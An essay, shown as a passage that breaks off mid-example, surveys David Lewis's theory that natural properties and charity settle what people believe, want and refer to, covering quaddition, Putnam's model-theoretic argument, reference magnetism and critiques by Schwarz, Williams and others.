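Suppose Karl was born on a Monday and knows it. He takes his blood-pressure tablets and looks both ways before crossing the road, which seems to show that he wants a long life. But an interpreter could instead ascribe the Monday desire, which is to live for an even number of weeks if he was born on a Monday and to live a long life otherwise. To explain why Karl takes the tablets, the interpreter can say he expects to live for an even number of weeks if he takes them and an odd number if he stops. Nothing Karl sees will correct this belief, because he will be dead before the final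 count is known. The interpretation also fits what Karl would do if somebody proved to him that he was born on a Tuesday, since he would then want a long life and would still take the tablets. Lewis used the same kind of trick to turn reasonable interpretations into perverse ones.

Charity counts against it for two reasons. Karl has no evidence that tablets affect whether the number of weeks is even, and the desire links length of life to the day of one's birth and a fact about arithmetic, though these are unrelated.

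If Ona wants the ferry to sail every day except in storms, she probably wants the passengers to be safe. The exception follows from that desire together with her beliefs about storms, so the interpreter does not have to write it into her basic values. An exception for the first Tuesday after an eclipse does not follow from anything else she plausibly wants, so the interpreter would have to add it as a separate clause.

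Naturalness helps less in the case of Mary's lunch, because mud is at least as natural as mushroom soup and has a shorter definition. Lewis says that charity involves presumptions besides eligibility, and one of those must exclude a basic desire for mud.

### Why this is not a guess about people

For Lewis, the presumption in favor of natural content helps settle what Karl wants. He therefore rejects two readings on which something else has already settled it, so that the presumption could turn out to match what Karl wants or not. The first treats the presumption as a psychological claim that people mostly happen to want fairly natural things, which a psychologist could test and might find false. The second treats it as advice to interpreters who lack evidence to be bold and bet on the natural content.

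On Lewis's view, the best interpretation alone settles what Karl wants, and the naturalness of the contents it assigns is part of what makes it the best. The presumption of naturalness is in this sense constitutive. Similarly, we don't need to survey the winners of spelling contests to know that they can usually spell, because contestants win by spelling well. Lewis himself draws a comparison with the laws of nature. A generalisation is a law because it belongs to the best overall account of the world, so we should expect laws to have the features that make such an account good.

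Lewis also rejects the suggestion that properties become natural because people take an interest in them. He needs natural properties to explain what people think about and want, so it would be circular to explain naturalness by people's interests.

His main reason for this is that he sees no alternative. If every property is equally suited to being wanted, perverse interpretations fit as well as ordinary ones, and the other constraints are too few to choose between them. He thinks only an objective difference among properties, applied from the start, can solve the problem. This is a strong argument that interpreters need some further constraint, at least for anyone who is sure that Karl does not want an even number of weeks. It is a weaker argument for naturalness in particular, because another objective ranking of contents might work as well.

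Although the presumption is constitutive, Lewis calls it defeasible, which means that enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. He explains how with an example from arithmetic.

### Addition and quaddition

The philosopher Saul Kripke found a puzzle in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Kripke invented an operation called quaddition, or "quus". In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, it works as follows:

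x quus y = x + y, if x + y is less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose Karl is a schoolboy who has never worked out a sum that came to 57 or more. He has written 50 as the answer to 20 + 30, which is correct whether the sign means plus or quus. Tomorrow his teacher will ask him for 40 + 30. He should answer 70 if he has been intending to add, and 5 if he has been intending to quadd. Everyone would say that he has been intending to add, and Kripke asks what makes that true.

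Karl's past answers cannot make it true, because they fit both operations. Nor can his saying "I meant that you should count the two piles together", because a determined sceptic can reinterpret "count" as he reinterpreted the plus sign. An instruction written in Karl's brain would need interpreting too. What Karl would say if his teacher asked him may not settle it either. Lewis points out that Karl might not answer at all. Faced with big numbers, he might put his homework away and complain that it was too hard. He might also make a mistake, since a child who is bad at arithmetic could answer 5 while trying to add.

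Most people first reply that adding means going on in the same way as the numbers get bigger, while quadding means doing something different. Nothing in Karl amounts to an intention to treat big numbers differently from small ones, so he intends to add. Lewis thinks this reply is correct, though philosophers tend to think it naive because the sceptic will ask what counts as the same way. Anyone who gives it needs a theory of properties on which cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. Adding is more natural than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction", although adding is not perfectly natural and quadding is not hopelessly unnatural.

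Karl therefore needs nothing special in his head to intend addition. If his states fit both interpretations equally well, he has the more eligible intention, which is to add. Lewis finds this ironic, because the sceptic was troubled to find no positive fact about Karl that favoured addition, yet addition is the default when no fact about him favours either operation.

Karl could still intend to quadd, but that would take a deliberate decision. Lewis imagines someone who already understands the words "addition" and "quaddition" and explicitly decides to take up quaddition from tomorrow to tease the philosophers. An interpretation on which this person still intends to add would fit badly, because we would have to explain away his decision and perhaps also his answer of 5 to the next large sum. At some point the poor fit outweighs addition's advantage in naturalness.

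Lewis does not say exactly where that point is. If Karl answers 5 once, when he is tired, he has made a mistake, but if he answers 5 every time for a year, corrects his friends when they say 70, and explains the rule to his little brother, he intends to quadd. There may be no definite answer in the cases between these. I do not think this is a serious fault in the theory, because our ordinary judgements are uncertain there too.

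Another explanation would appeal to what Karl ought to do. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, suggests that someone who means plus and answers 5 may be making a judgment he ought not to make. He leaves open whether such normative facts or the naturalness of addition determine what a person means when his dispositions are faulty or incomplete. But if we say that Karl ought to answer 70 because he intends to add, we assume what we wanted to explain. The explanation therefore needs standards of good reasoning that we can apply without already knowing what he intends.

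### Putnam's argument about words

Lewis's best-known use of natural properties concerns the meanings of words. According to this idea, called reference magnetism, a word refers to the more natural of the candidates that fit its use, other things being equal. Williams illustrates it with Isaac Newton's word "mass". Before the twentieth century, physicists used the word in a way that fitted two quantities about equally well, an object's rest mass and a relativistic quantity that also includes its energy of motion. If Newton was nevertheless referring to rest mass, something other than his use of the word must explain why. One possible explanation is that rest mass is the more natural quantity.

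The need for such an idea came from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. As Lewis reconstructs it, the argument targets global descriptivism, a theory that extends a sensible account of how people introduce new names. Suppose a detective gives the name "Jack the Ripper" to whoever committed certain murders. If exactly one person committed them, the name refers to that person. The detective could also name two murderers at once by describing how they are related. In both cases he relies on older words, such as "murder", that already have meanings. Global descriptivism applies the same account to the whole vocabulary, which leaves no older words to rely on. On this theory, the correct interpretation of a language is roughly the one that makes its speakers' total theory of the world true.

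Putnam's argument then takes four steps:

1. An interpretation is correct if it makes the speakers' total theory true.
2. If a theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some assignment of things and classes to its words will make it true.
3. So there is always a correct interpretation, and in fact there are a great many.
4. So the theory cannot be false, unless it is inconsistent or wrong about how many things there are.

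The second step sounds like the hard one, but it is nearly trivial. Take a tiny theory with four sentences: Rex is a dog, Tibbles is a cat, no cat is a dog, and every dog chases a cat. Suppose that Rex is in fact a timid animal who has never chased anything, so that the last sentence ought to be false. We leave the logical words alone and interpret the others like this:

| Word | What it stands for |
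|---|---|
| Rex | a certain teapot |
| Tibbles | the Moon |
| dog | the class containing only the teapot |
| cat | the class containing only the Moon |
| chases | the relation that the teapot has to the Moon, and nothing else has to anything |

All four sentences are now true. The only "dog" is the teapot, and it "chases" the Moon, which is a "cat". We could do the same for a much larger theory, because a predicate can stand for any class of things, and a relation word for any class of pairs.

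Putnam concluded that an ideal theory, one that had passed every test anyone could devise, could not misdescribe the world. Lewis notes that the argument seems to work equally well for theories far from ideal. He finds the conclusion incredible and rejects the argument's first step, because he thinks that making the theory true is at most part of what makes an interpretation correct.

We cannot avoid the problem by first settling when each sentence would be true. Williams describes how to change what words refer to without changing when whole sentences are true. Suppose we pair Rex and the teapot with each other, and everything else with itself. "Rex" now refers to the teapot, and "is a dog" applies to a thing if what it is paired with is a dog. "Rex is a dog" is then true in the same circumstances as before, because it still depends on whether Rex, who is paired with the teapot, is a dog.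 If we reinterpret every word this way, every sentence keeps its truth conditions, but many words refer to the wrong things.

### Eligible referents

In 1980 the philosopher G. H. Merrill, who was not himself one of Putnam's opponents, suggested that they should reply that words can stand only for classes that respect the real similarities and differences among things. Lewis accepted the suggestion. The class containing only the teapot is a poor candidate for "dog", and the relation that connects only the teapot and the Moon is a poor candidate for "chases". If we insist on better candidates, there may be no way to make the theory about Rex true. Theories can then be false, so finding a true one is an achievement.

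Merrill treated eligibility as all or nothing, but Lewis has to treat it as a matter of degree because people do refer to strange things. Philosophers use the word "grue", and Lewis refers to the sum of some coffee, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances the eligibility of the referents against the truth of what speakers say, so it does not have to use the most natural properties there are. That is why people had words for sticks, stones and cats long before anyone had a word for the colour of a quark, even though quark colour is a more natural property than being a cat.

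Individual things differ in eligibility too. Lewis compares his cat Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of air and miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is more eligible because he has a clear boundary, where density and chemical composition change abruptly, which the chunk lacks. But Lewis admits that Quine's undetached rabbit-parts are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, so he expects some indeterminacy to remain.

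### "Just more theory"

Putnam had an answer to any such proposal. If we say that words must refer to natural classes, we add one more claim to our total theory, and he had already shown that every consistent theory is true under some assignment. In the example of Rex, we can let "natural" apply to the class containing only the teapot, along with whatever other classes we have used. The sentence "'dog' stands for a natural class" then comes out true, even though "dog" still stands for the teapot. Putnam concluded that the new constraint is "just more theory" and does nothing to limit interpretation.

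Lewis replies that Putnam has misunderstood what a constraint is. A correct interpretation has to assign natural classes to words, and making the sentence "words refer to natural classes" true is not enough. Similarly, if an airline accepts only suitcases that weigh less than 20 kilos, a passenger cannot get a heavier one on board by labelling it "less than 20 kilos" and explaining that he uses "kilo" for a larger unit.

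Putnam could ask how Lewis's own word "natural" comes to refer to natural classes. If Lewis answers with the same theory, he seems to beg the question, and if he answers with a different one, Putnam can ask the same question about that one. Lewis thinks this shows only that a sceptic can set up a debate so that nobody can beat him, and that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". The theory may still be correct, and his word "natural" may have a definite meaning because of the constraint he is using it to describe. Stalnaker, who doubts much else in Lewis's account, finds this reply wholly persuasive. He adds that the speakers whose words we are interpreting never have to accept the constraint, because it belongs to a theorist's account of how they are related to the world, and any such account has to be in some language.

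I think Lewis and Stalnaker are right about this. But their reply works for any constraint, including the more popular one that a word must have the right causal connection with what it refers to. Lewis rejects that constraint because he thinks causal connections matter to reference only when they are part of what speakers believe. For example, I take "beech" to refer to whatever trees are the source of my use of the word.

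Chalmers turns this argument against him. "Gold" refers to the element, not to the less natural disjunctive kind that includes fool's gold. But ordinary speakers who know the facts will themselves say that "gold" refers only to the element, which suggests that they already think of gold as a single natural kind. They care much less about whether "Canberra" picks out something natural. So naturalness, like causation, may matter only when it is part of what speakers have in mind. If naturalness could override their judgements, "Europe" might really refer to a neat rectangle on the map, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. Chalmers finds this clearly unattractive. At most, he thinks, naturalness decides between candidates that a speaker's informed and rational judgements leave open.

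### Words, beliefs and goals

People often speak of natural properties as "magnets" without saying what they attract. Lewis's writings suggest three claims: natural properties attract words, they attract beliefs, and they attract goals. These claims need different support, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

Putnam's argument concerns the claim about words. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* explains that, because Lewis puts attitudes before language, natural properties first help to settle what we think about, and our words then get their reference from our thoughts. A language can have words for very unnatural properties if its speakers have some use for them. We have the word "grue" because Goodman defined it, and we can't learn from his definition what anyone believes about emeralds or wants to do with them.

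The theory of evidence helps support the claim about beliefs. Someone who has seen only green emeralds and expects the buried ones to be blue is reasoning badly, so an interpreter has a reason not to ascribe that expectation without good grounds. This reason doesn't depend on language, so it also applies to a crow that has learned which berries are safe to eat.

Nothing similar supports the claim about goals. Imagine a collector who reasons excellently and wants only grue emeralds, for their own sake. He fully expects every emerald that miners dig up after 2100 to be green, so he buys green ones now, knowing that his grandchildren, if they share his taste, will probably find nothing to add to the collection. His goal is very odd, but he has not misread any evidence or reasoned badly in having it. If Karl merely buys green emeralds, Lewis would still have us say that Karl wants green ones.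 Before ascribing the collector's goal to Karl, Lewis would ask for something more, such as instructions to Karl's heirs to refuse green stones found after 2100. Lewis's reason is that, unless some goals are more eligible than others, Karl's purchases would be no better evidence for the ordinary goal than for the collector's.

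## Whether naturalness adds anything to charity

An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity might not need Lewis's ranking of goals by eligibility, because he already presumes that Karl wants what it would be reasonable for someone with Karl's life to want. Hardly anyone has a reason to collect grue emeralds, and the interpreter can see this without knowing which properties are natural.

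Lewis counts eligibility as part of charity, so we have to separate it from the rest of charity before we can ask what it adds. Suppose Ines and Tom both know all the physical facts about Karl. They both require his attitudes to fit his evidence and behaviour, and presume that his beliefs and desires are reasonable. The only difference is that Tom also prefers contents with shorter definitions in terms of perfectly natural properties. Does Tom ever have good grounds for rejecting an interpretation that Ines accepts? Even if he doesn't, naturalness might still explain why some beliefs and desires are more reasonable than others.

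### Mud, soup and kangaroos

Anscombe introduced the example of a saucer of mud in the 1950s to challenge the idea that a person can want anything at all. Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud, and when we ask what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything. Anscombe thought we would then try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps mud is a symbol of something to him, or he finds it delightful, or he just wants something to call his own. Any of these answers would make his desire intelligible. If he rejects them all, it is no longer clear what we mean by saying he wants it.

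Her argument does not depend on how natural mud is. She also gave the example of a twig of mountain ash, and mountain ash is a real botanical kind. A basic desire for either is puzzling because we can't see what would be good about having it.

Schwarz argues that this sort of judgement can do most of what Lewis wanted naturalness to do. Tom's extra preference does not help him reject the mud explanation, since mud is about as natural as soup. Schwarz then considers an interpretation that naturalness does count against, on which Mary wants mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is observing it, and believes that the waiter has brought her some. She will never see it as a kangaroo, so nothing she sees will correct her. Defining this soup requires definitions of ordinary soup, kangaroos and observation, so Tom has a reason to reject the interpretation. But wanting such a soup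 is even more unusual than wanting mud, so if Ines's presumptions about what people want exclude the mud, they should exclude the kangaroo too.

Ines cannot presume that Mary wants the sorts of things we want, because our desires have content too, and a theory of what gives desires their content should not take ours for granted. Schwarz therefore suggests replacing this presumption with particular principles, such as that people do not have a basic desire for mud. We could add that people do not believe soup turns into kangaroos. Lewis would derive this last principle from a general preference for natural contents, but Schwarz doubts that we need the general preference. Because Lewis left it to physicists to find the perfectly natural properties, his general principle would have more support if it were common sense that fundamental physics is the final authority on what people believe and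 want, which Schwarz doubts.

The weakness of this proposal is that it needs an endless list of particular principles. A principle that mentions kangaroos would need a counterpart for wallabies, and one that mentions the first Tuesday after an eclipse would need a counterpart for the second. Nobody has learned these principles one by one, yet anyone can reject a new example on first hearing it, so people must be relying on something more general. This could be a preference for natural contents or, closer to Anscombe's view, a presumption that people want things only if there is something to be said for having them.

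In the earlier *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, Schwarz also questions how much indeterminacy would remain without naturalness. Lewis's proof concerns a single subject, but his full theory interprets a state by its role in everyone who is or might have been in it. Some of those possible people would presumably behave differently if the state were a belief about grue things rather than green ones. This helps with Goodman's definition of "grue", which mentions a date, because we can ask whether someone in Karl's state who dug up a green emerald after 2100 would be surprised. It does not help with Mary's soup, because no actual or possible person can observe what the soup does when nobody is observing it.

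### What changed in 1983

Schwarz also points out that Lewis's theory was nearly complete before he believed in natural properties. Lewis published his account of language in 1969 and his account of interpretation in 1974, accepted natural properties around 1983, and made no major revisions afterwards. When he summarised his philosophy of language in 1986, he did not mention naturalness.

These dates show that Lewis could state his theory without naturalness, but not that the theory worked. His 1974 formula allowed invented values, such as the one that favours soup for people with lives like ours and mud for anyone with exactly Mary's life. Naturalness gives Tom a reason to reject this value, because its definition joins two unrelated conditions. If Ines had only the 1974 formula, Tom would have the better theory. Lewis was right that he had stated too few constraints, but Ines might be able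 to reject the invented value another way, such as by asking what reason anyone could have to hold it.

Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree with Schwarz mainly about what Lewis believed determines the reference of words. They think Lewis meant what he wrote in reply to Putnam, that a word refers to whatever best combines naturalness with making its users' theory true. Schwarz thinks Lewis defended this view only because he was granting Putnam's assumptions. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride cite Lewis's letters, including one from 2001 in which he says that fairly determinate thought or language requires reference magnetism. Schwarz replies in *Lewis on magnetism* that this is compatible with his reading, on which Lewis believed that naturalness helps to settle what people think and want, and so indirectly what their words mean.

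Both sides therefore agree that Lewis thought beliefs and desires needed the naturalness constraint. Schwarz criticises Lewis by claiming that they don't need it, and the letters can't show whether he is right. But he also complains that Lewis said very little about how the naturalness of properties limits the probabilities and utilities we ascribe to people. To answer that complaint, the critics would need to find something more detailed than a remark in a letter.

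### Naturalness as part of good reasoning

Weatherson thinks naturalness matters a great deal to interpretation, but only because it matters to rationality. On his reading, Lewis changed his theory of rational belief in 1983 and left the rest of his theory of interpretation unchanged. Charity favours green over grue in Karl's case only because the belief about grue would need more evidence to justify it. If Weatherson is right, Ines has already been relying on naturalness, because she needs it to judge which beliefs are reasonable.

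Weatherson argues that everyone needs a distinction of this kind. Every emerald we have observed is green, but each also has the property of being green if observed and purple if not, and similar properties with blue, red or any other colour in place of purple. If we had equal reason to generalise from each of these properties, we would have equal reason to expect the next emerald to be green, purple, blue or red. The same would be true of everything else, so nobody could learn anything from experience.

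This shows that some properties are better suited to generalisation than others, but they may not be the ones Lewis called natural. Weatherson uses "E-natural" for properties that we can rationally generalise about and "M-natural" for properties that appear in the laws of nature and make things resemble one another. We generalise easily about colours, though they are not especially M-natural. Being an electron is very M-natural, but Weatherson doubts that we could rationally draw conclusions about all electrons from observing one unless we knew that it was M-natural.

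Weatherson also argues from Lewis's view that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. In believing that all emeralds are green, Karl ascribes to himself the property of being in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has that property, so sharing it does not make things alike. The same is true of being in a world where all emeralds are grue. The two properties hardly differ in M-naturalness, but it takes much more evidence to believe that one has the second. Weatherson concludes that interpretation depends on E-naturalness. Lewis could answer that "green" has a shorter definition than "grue", so the first property should also have a shorter definition than the second. That would save his measure in this case, but it would not explain why colours in general are so easy to learn about.

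Weatherson's argument is convincing for beliefs, but it is hard to see how to extend it to goals. The collector of grue emeralds makes no bad predictions about them. To exclude his goal, we would need to rank things by how reasonable it is to want them, and that ranking might have little to do with either M-naturalness or E-naturalness.

### Money, checkmate and marriage

A presumption in favour of natural contents seems to count against interpretations that are obviously correct, because ordinary goals can be very far from natural in physical terms. For example, Mary may want to be married, Karl may want to checkmate his brother, and a miser may want money for its own sake. Money has taken the form of shells, metal discs, paper and records in a bank's computers. In checkmate, one player attacks the other's king and leaves it no legal escape, but the king may be a piece of ivory, a picture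 on a screen, or no object at all if the players call out their moves without a board.

Lewis has a good reply. The presumption is comparative, so checkmate does not have to be a natural goal, only more natural than any other that fits Karl equally well. Holding a piece of ivory is a more natural goal, but it fits Karl badly, because he is just as keen to win on a screen. "Checkmate, except on Mondays" adds a clause to the definition of checkmate, so it is less natural. Lewis could add that most people want money only for what it will buy, so their basic values can be fairly natural even if the desires they derive from those values and their beliefs about banks are not.

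However, exceptions do not always make a definition longer. Suppose the only way to define checkmate physically is to list the forms that a game can take. A goal that leaves out spoken games then has a shorter definition than checkmate. An interpreter could say that Karl has this goal, and that he tries to win spoken games because he thinks each one moves ivory pieces on a hidden board. This interpretation can be made to fit, and naturalness favours the goal it ascribes. We reject it because Karl has no reason to believe in the hidden boards or to care whether a game has pieces.

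A defender of naturalness could try to define checkmate by what the players do with the pieces rather than by what the pieces are made of. That definition would have to mention rules and players, which are no easier to define physically. We know that Karl wants to win spoken games as well, even though nobody knows how long the definition would be, so its length seems unlikely to be what makes this true.

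### Reasons in place of naturalness

Robert Williams has developed a theory with no separate preference for natural contents. His *Normative Reference Magnets* distinguishes structural from substantive rationality. Structural rationality concerns the pattern of someone's attitudes, which decision theory studies. Substantive rationality also depends on which particular things the person believes and wants. For example, someone who doesn't care what happens to her on future Tuesdays may be structurally rational, but she has no good reason to disregard them.

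In Williams's theory, the correct interpretation is the one that represents the subject as being as rational as possible in both respects, given her experiences and her dispositions to act. He explains substantive rationality as responding properly to good reasons. Mary has no good reason to want mud for its own sake, so the mud explanation represents her as less rational than the ordinary one does.

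Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, gives an example. An enemy throws a rock at Sally, who has no language, and she moves out of its path. We would say she believes the rock is coming towards her and wants to avoid being hit. A perverse interpreter says she believes the rock is moving away, wants it to hit her and cause her pain, and moves because she thinks this will magically make it turn round and hit her. Naturalness cannot explain what is wrong with this interpretation, since moving away is as natural as approaching, and being in pain is as natural as being free of it. But the interpretation makes Sally irrational, since she can see the rock coming and has every reason not to want the pain. Pautz notes that the theory allows for some irrationality, and implies only that the correct interpretation keeps it to a minimum.

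Williams can still explain why natural properties seemed so important. If they are better to generalise from, interpreting Karl as thinking about green emeralds makes him more reasonable than interpreting him as thinking about grue ones. But this applies only when Karl generalises. Suppose he learns the word "grue" from Goodman and sensibly refuses to draw conclusions about unobserved emeralds from the grue ones he has seen. Interpreting his "grue" as meaning green would make him less reasonable, because he would be ignoring good evidence. Williams therefore rejects a general preference for natural contents and keeps one only for cases where people generalise. Someone who thinks it equally rational to start out expecting grue emeralds would reject even this limited preference.

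Imogen Dickie questioned the link between naturalness and reasonable belief by describing a world in which a demon with a tennis racquet hits balls on a whim. Sally sees several red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. Colour does not help explain how anything moves in this world, so it is not obvious why thinking about red would make her more reasonable than thinking about some gerrymandered property. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that her conclusion is still justified, because it is the best explanation of what she has seen. He admits that this depends on whether a property's fitness to explain things can vary from world to world. If it can, and reasonable belief depends on it, then naturalness, which most philosophers think cannot vary, is not what makes Sally's belief reasonable.

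Williams concentrates on reasons for belief. Pautz observes that Williams says less about what makes a basic desire reasonable, and suggests that feelings could provide the reasons. Pain would give Sally a reason to want it to stop, much as seeing the rock gives her a reason to believe that it is there. This works well for the rock case and perhaps for the mud case. It works less well for Karl's wish that strangers he never meets should be well, because he will feel the same whether or not they are. Lewis's proof relied on that sort of wish, so Williams needs other people's suffering to give Karl a reason too.

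### Eligible values

Susan Hurley's *Natural Reasons* (1994) also gave values a part in interpretation. It applied arguments from Wittgenstein and Davidson to decision theory and extended Lewis's idea of eligibility to values. On this view, some ends are better candidates for desire than others, just as some properties are better candidates for thought. Being kind to a friend could then be an eligible goal however long its physical definition, and an exception for eclipses could be ineligible because nothing of value depends on it. As in Lewis's account, eligibility does not depend on the interpreter's tastes.

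One could also try to treat values as natural properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who think moral facts are irreducible may regard goodness as perfectly natural. But naturalness would not tell us which values someone has in mind. Williams imagines a community of egoists who blame one another for failing to pursue their own interests, and call such failures "wrong". Being against one's interests may be as natural as being wrong, if economists or psychologists need it for their explanations. Taking "wrong" to mean "against one's interests" also makes more of what the egoists say true. An interpreter who relied on naturalness and truth would therefore have to conclude that the egoists are not talking about wrongness, and so are not mistaken about it. Williams thinks they are talking about wrongness, because they blame people for what they call "wrong",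 and only real wrongness would make that blame reasonable.

### Subjects with alien values

These proposals make facts about what people want depend on facts about what is reasonable. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, accepts this. He starts from physical facts and facts about when beliefs and actions are justified, and he does not try to reduce the facts about justification to anything else. If the facts about justification are objective, an interpreter with a taste for mud does not change what Mary wants by interpreting her. But anyone trying to work out what Mary wants still has to use his own opinions about what is reasonable, and he will misunderstand her if they are wrong.

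A subject whose values really are unreasonable by our standards is a harder problem, because even a perfect judge of reasons might misread it. An alien might spend its days laying shells in straight lines because it wants such lines for their own sake. A charitable interpreter would look for a better reason. He might say that the alien wants fish and believes the lines attract them, and so mistake its strange goal for an ordinary goal combined with a false belief.

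Charity does not always lead to this mistake. If the creature learns quickly about everything else but goes on laying out shells after years without a fish, the belief about fish is very unreasonable, and ascribing the strange goal may make the creature more reasonable overall. But the interpreter can instead ascribe a belief that no evidence could correct, such as that every line of shells feeds a hungry animal on a shore the creature will never visit. He then has to compare an odd goal and sensible beliefs with a kind goal and an odd belief. Williams's theory has no rule for how much unreasonable belief to accept in order to avoid an unreasonable goal.

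Williams discusses a related case about moral beliefs. Sarpek is a Klingon, a warrior alien from *Star Trek*, whose moral code centres on personal honour and eliminating impurity. He blames Theresa for an act of kindness. Williams suggests that Sarpek's upbringing may give him good grounds for his moral opinions. If so, he is thinking about wrongness and is mistaken about it. If his opinions are unreasonable as well as mistaken, it may be indeterminate whether he is thinking about wrongness at all. But one might instead think that Sarpek understands honour perfectly well and has no interest in what we call wrong. Williams's theory makes this hard to say as long as Sarpek's judgements lead him to blame people.

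One reply is to use different standards for different kinds of creature. Lewis's theory already interprets a state by its role in a subject's own kind, and Williams says we could interpret an alien if we had a specification of alien rationality, or a theory of rationality free of human presuppositions. He admits that we have neither. He also allows interpretations to take different forms for octopuses, aliens or future AI systems, some of which might think in something more like maps than sentences. That would help us describe how the creature represents its shells, but not decide whether it wants them for their own sake. And we can hardly infer the right standard from the creature's values if we need the standard to find out what it values.

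Williams also suggests that the right constraints depend on why we interpret others. In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, he imagines a community that reports lengths without units. They say a table's length is 2, while their neighbours say it is about 6.6. Neither is wrong, but each has chosen a unit arbitrarily without noticing. Williams asks whether charity or naturalness might be a similarly arbitrary part of our talk about belief and desire. He thinks charity is not arbitrary, because one purpose of ascribing beliefs and desires is to find people we can reason with, and we can reason only with people who respond to reasons. But he accepts that someone who only wanted to predict others' behaviour might have reason to use other constraints.

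This is a sensible account of why we interpret Mary charitably. We have no such reason to be charitable to the creature with the shells if we only want to know where it will put the next shell. But if different purposes support different interpretations, an interpretationist has to say which purpose settles what the creature really wants, or accept that nothing settles it.

Naturalness has an advantage here because we can apply it without deciding what is worth wanting. A straight line of shells is a fairly simple goal, so Tom can attribute it to the creature more readily than Ines can, while still rejecting "straight lines, except after an eclipse". The same tolerance is a fault when he interprets Mary, because it gives him no objection to the mud. Naturalness would also be less useful if the creature's goals were more like ours. If the creature were trying to win a game as complicated as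 chess, Tom would again need a physical definition that nobody knows how to write.

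## What the naturalness constraint assumes about the world

An interpreter can use naturalness to compare an alien's possible goals without sharing the alien's values. But this works only if some properties really are more natural than others, whatever the interpreter or the alien cares about. Lewis believed that they are, and his account of interpretation contains an argument for it:

1. Subjects have fairly determinate goals.
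2. The requirement of fit does not determine those goals.
3. Charity can determine them only if there is an objective ranking of properties.
4. So there is an objective ranking of properties.

A ranking is objective in this sense if it does not depend on who is interpreting or on what anyone finds similar. Lewis's proof about exchanging equivalent worlds supports the second premise, but the first and third are easier to dispute. Schwarz's *Reference Magnetism* gives the general form of the argument for words. If a word's use leaves open which of several things it refers to, but it still refers to one of them, something besides its use must favour that one. This conclusion is modest because that something could be anything, and only the third premise makes it a conclusion about properties.

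Someone who is sure that no property is objectively more natural than another could run the argument in reverse, accepting the second and third premises and concluding that nobody has determinate goals. Lewis would not consider this. He calls it a "Moorean fact" that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation, and treats thought the same way. The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who was more certain that he had hands than of any premise in an argument that he might not.

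In his reply to Putnam, Lewis openly accepts that the solution requires "an objective inegalitarianism of classifications", on which grue things are not all of a kind in the way that spheres or bits of gold are. Putnam had called this sort of talk "spooky" and medieval-sounding. Lewis answered that if medieval philosophers recognised objective divisions in the world, that was to their credit.

Some philosophers use the naturalness constraint without assuming as much about the world. Drobňák (2018), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, contrasts Sider, who calls eligibility "starkly metaphysical", with Weatherson, who explains it by how much evidence a belief requires. Weatherson still accepts length of definition in the world's basic terms as a rule of thumb, because he thinks it gives the right verdicts. Drobňák objects that nobody has shown that the two measures agree, and that even where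 they do, an argument may depend on why the verdict is right. Suppose a desire for long life is more eligible than Lewis's desire about Mondays on both measures. If that is because the desired property has a shorter definition, the verdict holds for Martians too, but if it is because of evidence, we first have to show that Martians should learn from evidence as we do.

Writers who take a thesis about words from Lewis cannot simply rely on his authority, because Schwarz's *Against magnetism* denies that he held it. They need their own argument for the thesis, and they have to decide whether to accept the metaphysics that comes with Lewis's argument.

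### How determinate goals have to be

Daniel Dennett accepts rival interpretations more readily than Lewis does. His 1991 paper *Real Patterns* compares interpreting someone to finding a pattern in an image spoiled by random dots. One observer may see a simple pattern with many stray dots, and another a more complicated pattern with fewer. Both descriptions are useful, and neither has to be the only true one. Similarly, suppose Karl gives money to a theatre. One interpreter says he wants fame and treats his occasional anonymous gifts as lapses. Another says he loves the theatre and treats his occasional boasting as a lapse. Both interpreters predict most of what Karl does, but they go wrong on different occasions. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found Karl's real desires.

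This seems reasonable in Karl's case, but it does not weaken the first premise much. Dennett's rival interpretations fit imperfectly and disagree about ordinary motives, whereas Lewis's perverse interpretations fit perfectly and ascribe a wish that strangers be in agony. Dennett would not accept the perverse interpretations as equally good, because he tells an interpreter to start with the beliefs and desires a creature ought to have in its circumstances, which is a form of charity.

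Dennett also doubts that serious ties are common. He constructed a small crossword with two complete solutions to show that a tie is possible, but a large crossword with two solutions is very hard to make. However, a crossword's clues already have meanings, whereas an interpreter who has only Karl's evidence and behaviour can easily produce a perverse second solution by exchanging equivalent worlds. If ties are rare in practice, it is because we have already excluded most of the candidate interpretations.

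On the first premise, Schwarz agrees that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation, but he considers it a prejudice to think that the interpretation is perfectly determinate. Lewis left some indeterminacy too, since he never said exactly how to weigh the constraints and denied that beliefs have precise numerical strengths.

Schwarz also warns that the obvious truth of "'London' refers to London" does not show that the word's reference is determinate. The sentence would be true even if "London" were indeterminate between two things, because we would be using the same indeterminate word to say what it refers to. The same goes for goals. The obvious truth of "Karl wants a long life" does not show that Karl's desire is determinate, because if "a long life" were indeterminate between two contents, the sentence would still be a true report of a desire with the same indeterminacy.

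Our certainty that Karl does not hope strangers are in agony gives the premise better support. We are less certain when the possible contents of his desires are more similar. If Karl has never thought about the difference between a long life and a long life free of serious illness, few people have a firm view about which he wants. The first premise therefore supports a ranking good enough to exclude the agony and the Mondays, but not one that orders every pair of properties.

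### Green, grue and bleen

Length of definition seems to provide an objective ranking, because anyone can count connectives. But Goodman showed that the count depends on the words we start with. He paired "grue" with a second invented word, "bleen":

grue = green and observed before 2100, or blue and not observed before 2100

bleen = blue and observed before 2100, or green and not observed before 2100

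Now imagine people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. They can define our words as follows:

green = grue and observed before 2100, or bleen and not observed before 2100

blue = bleen and observed before 2100, or grue and not observed before 2100

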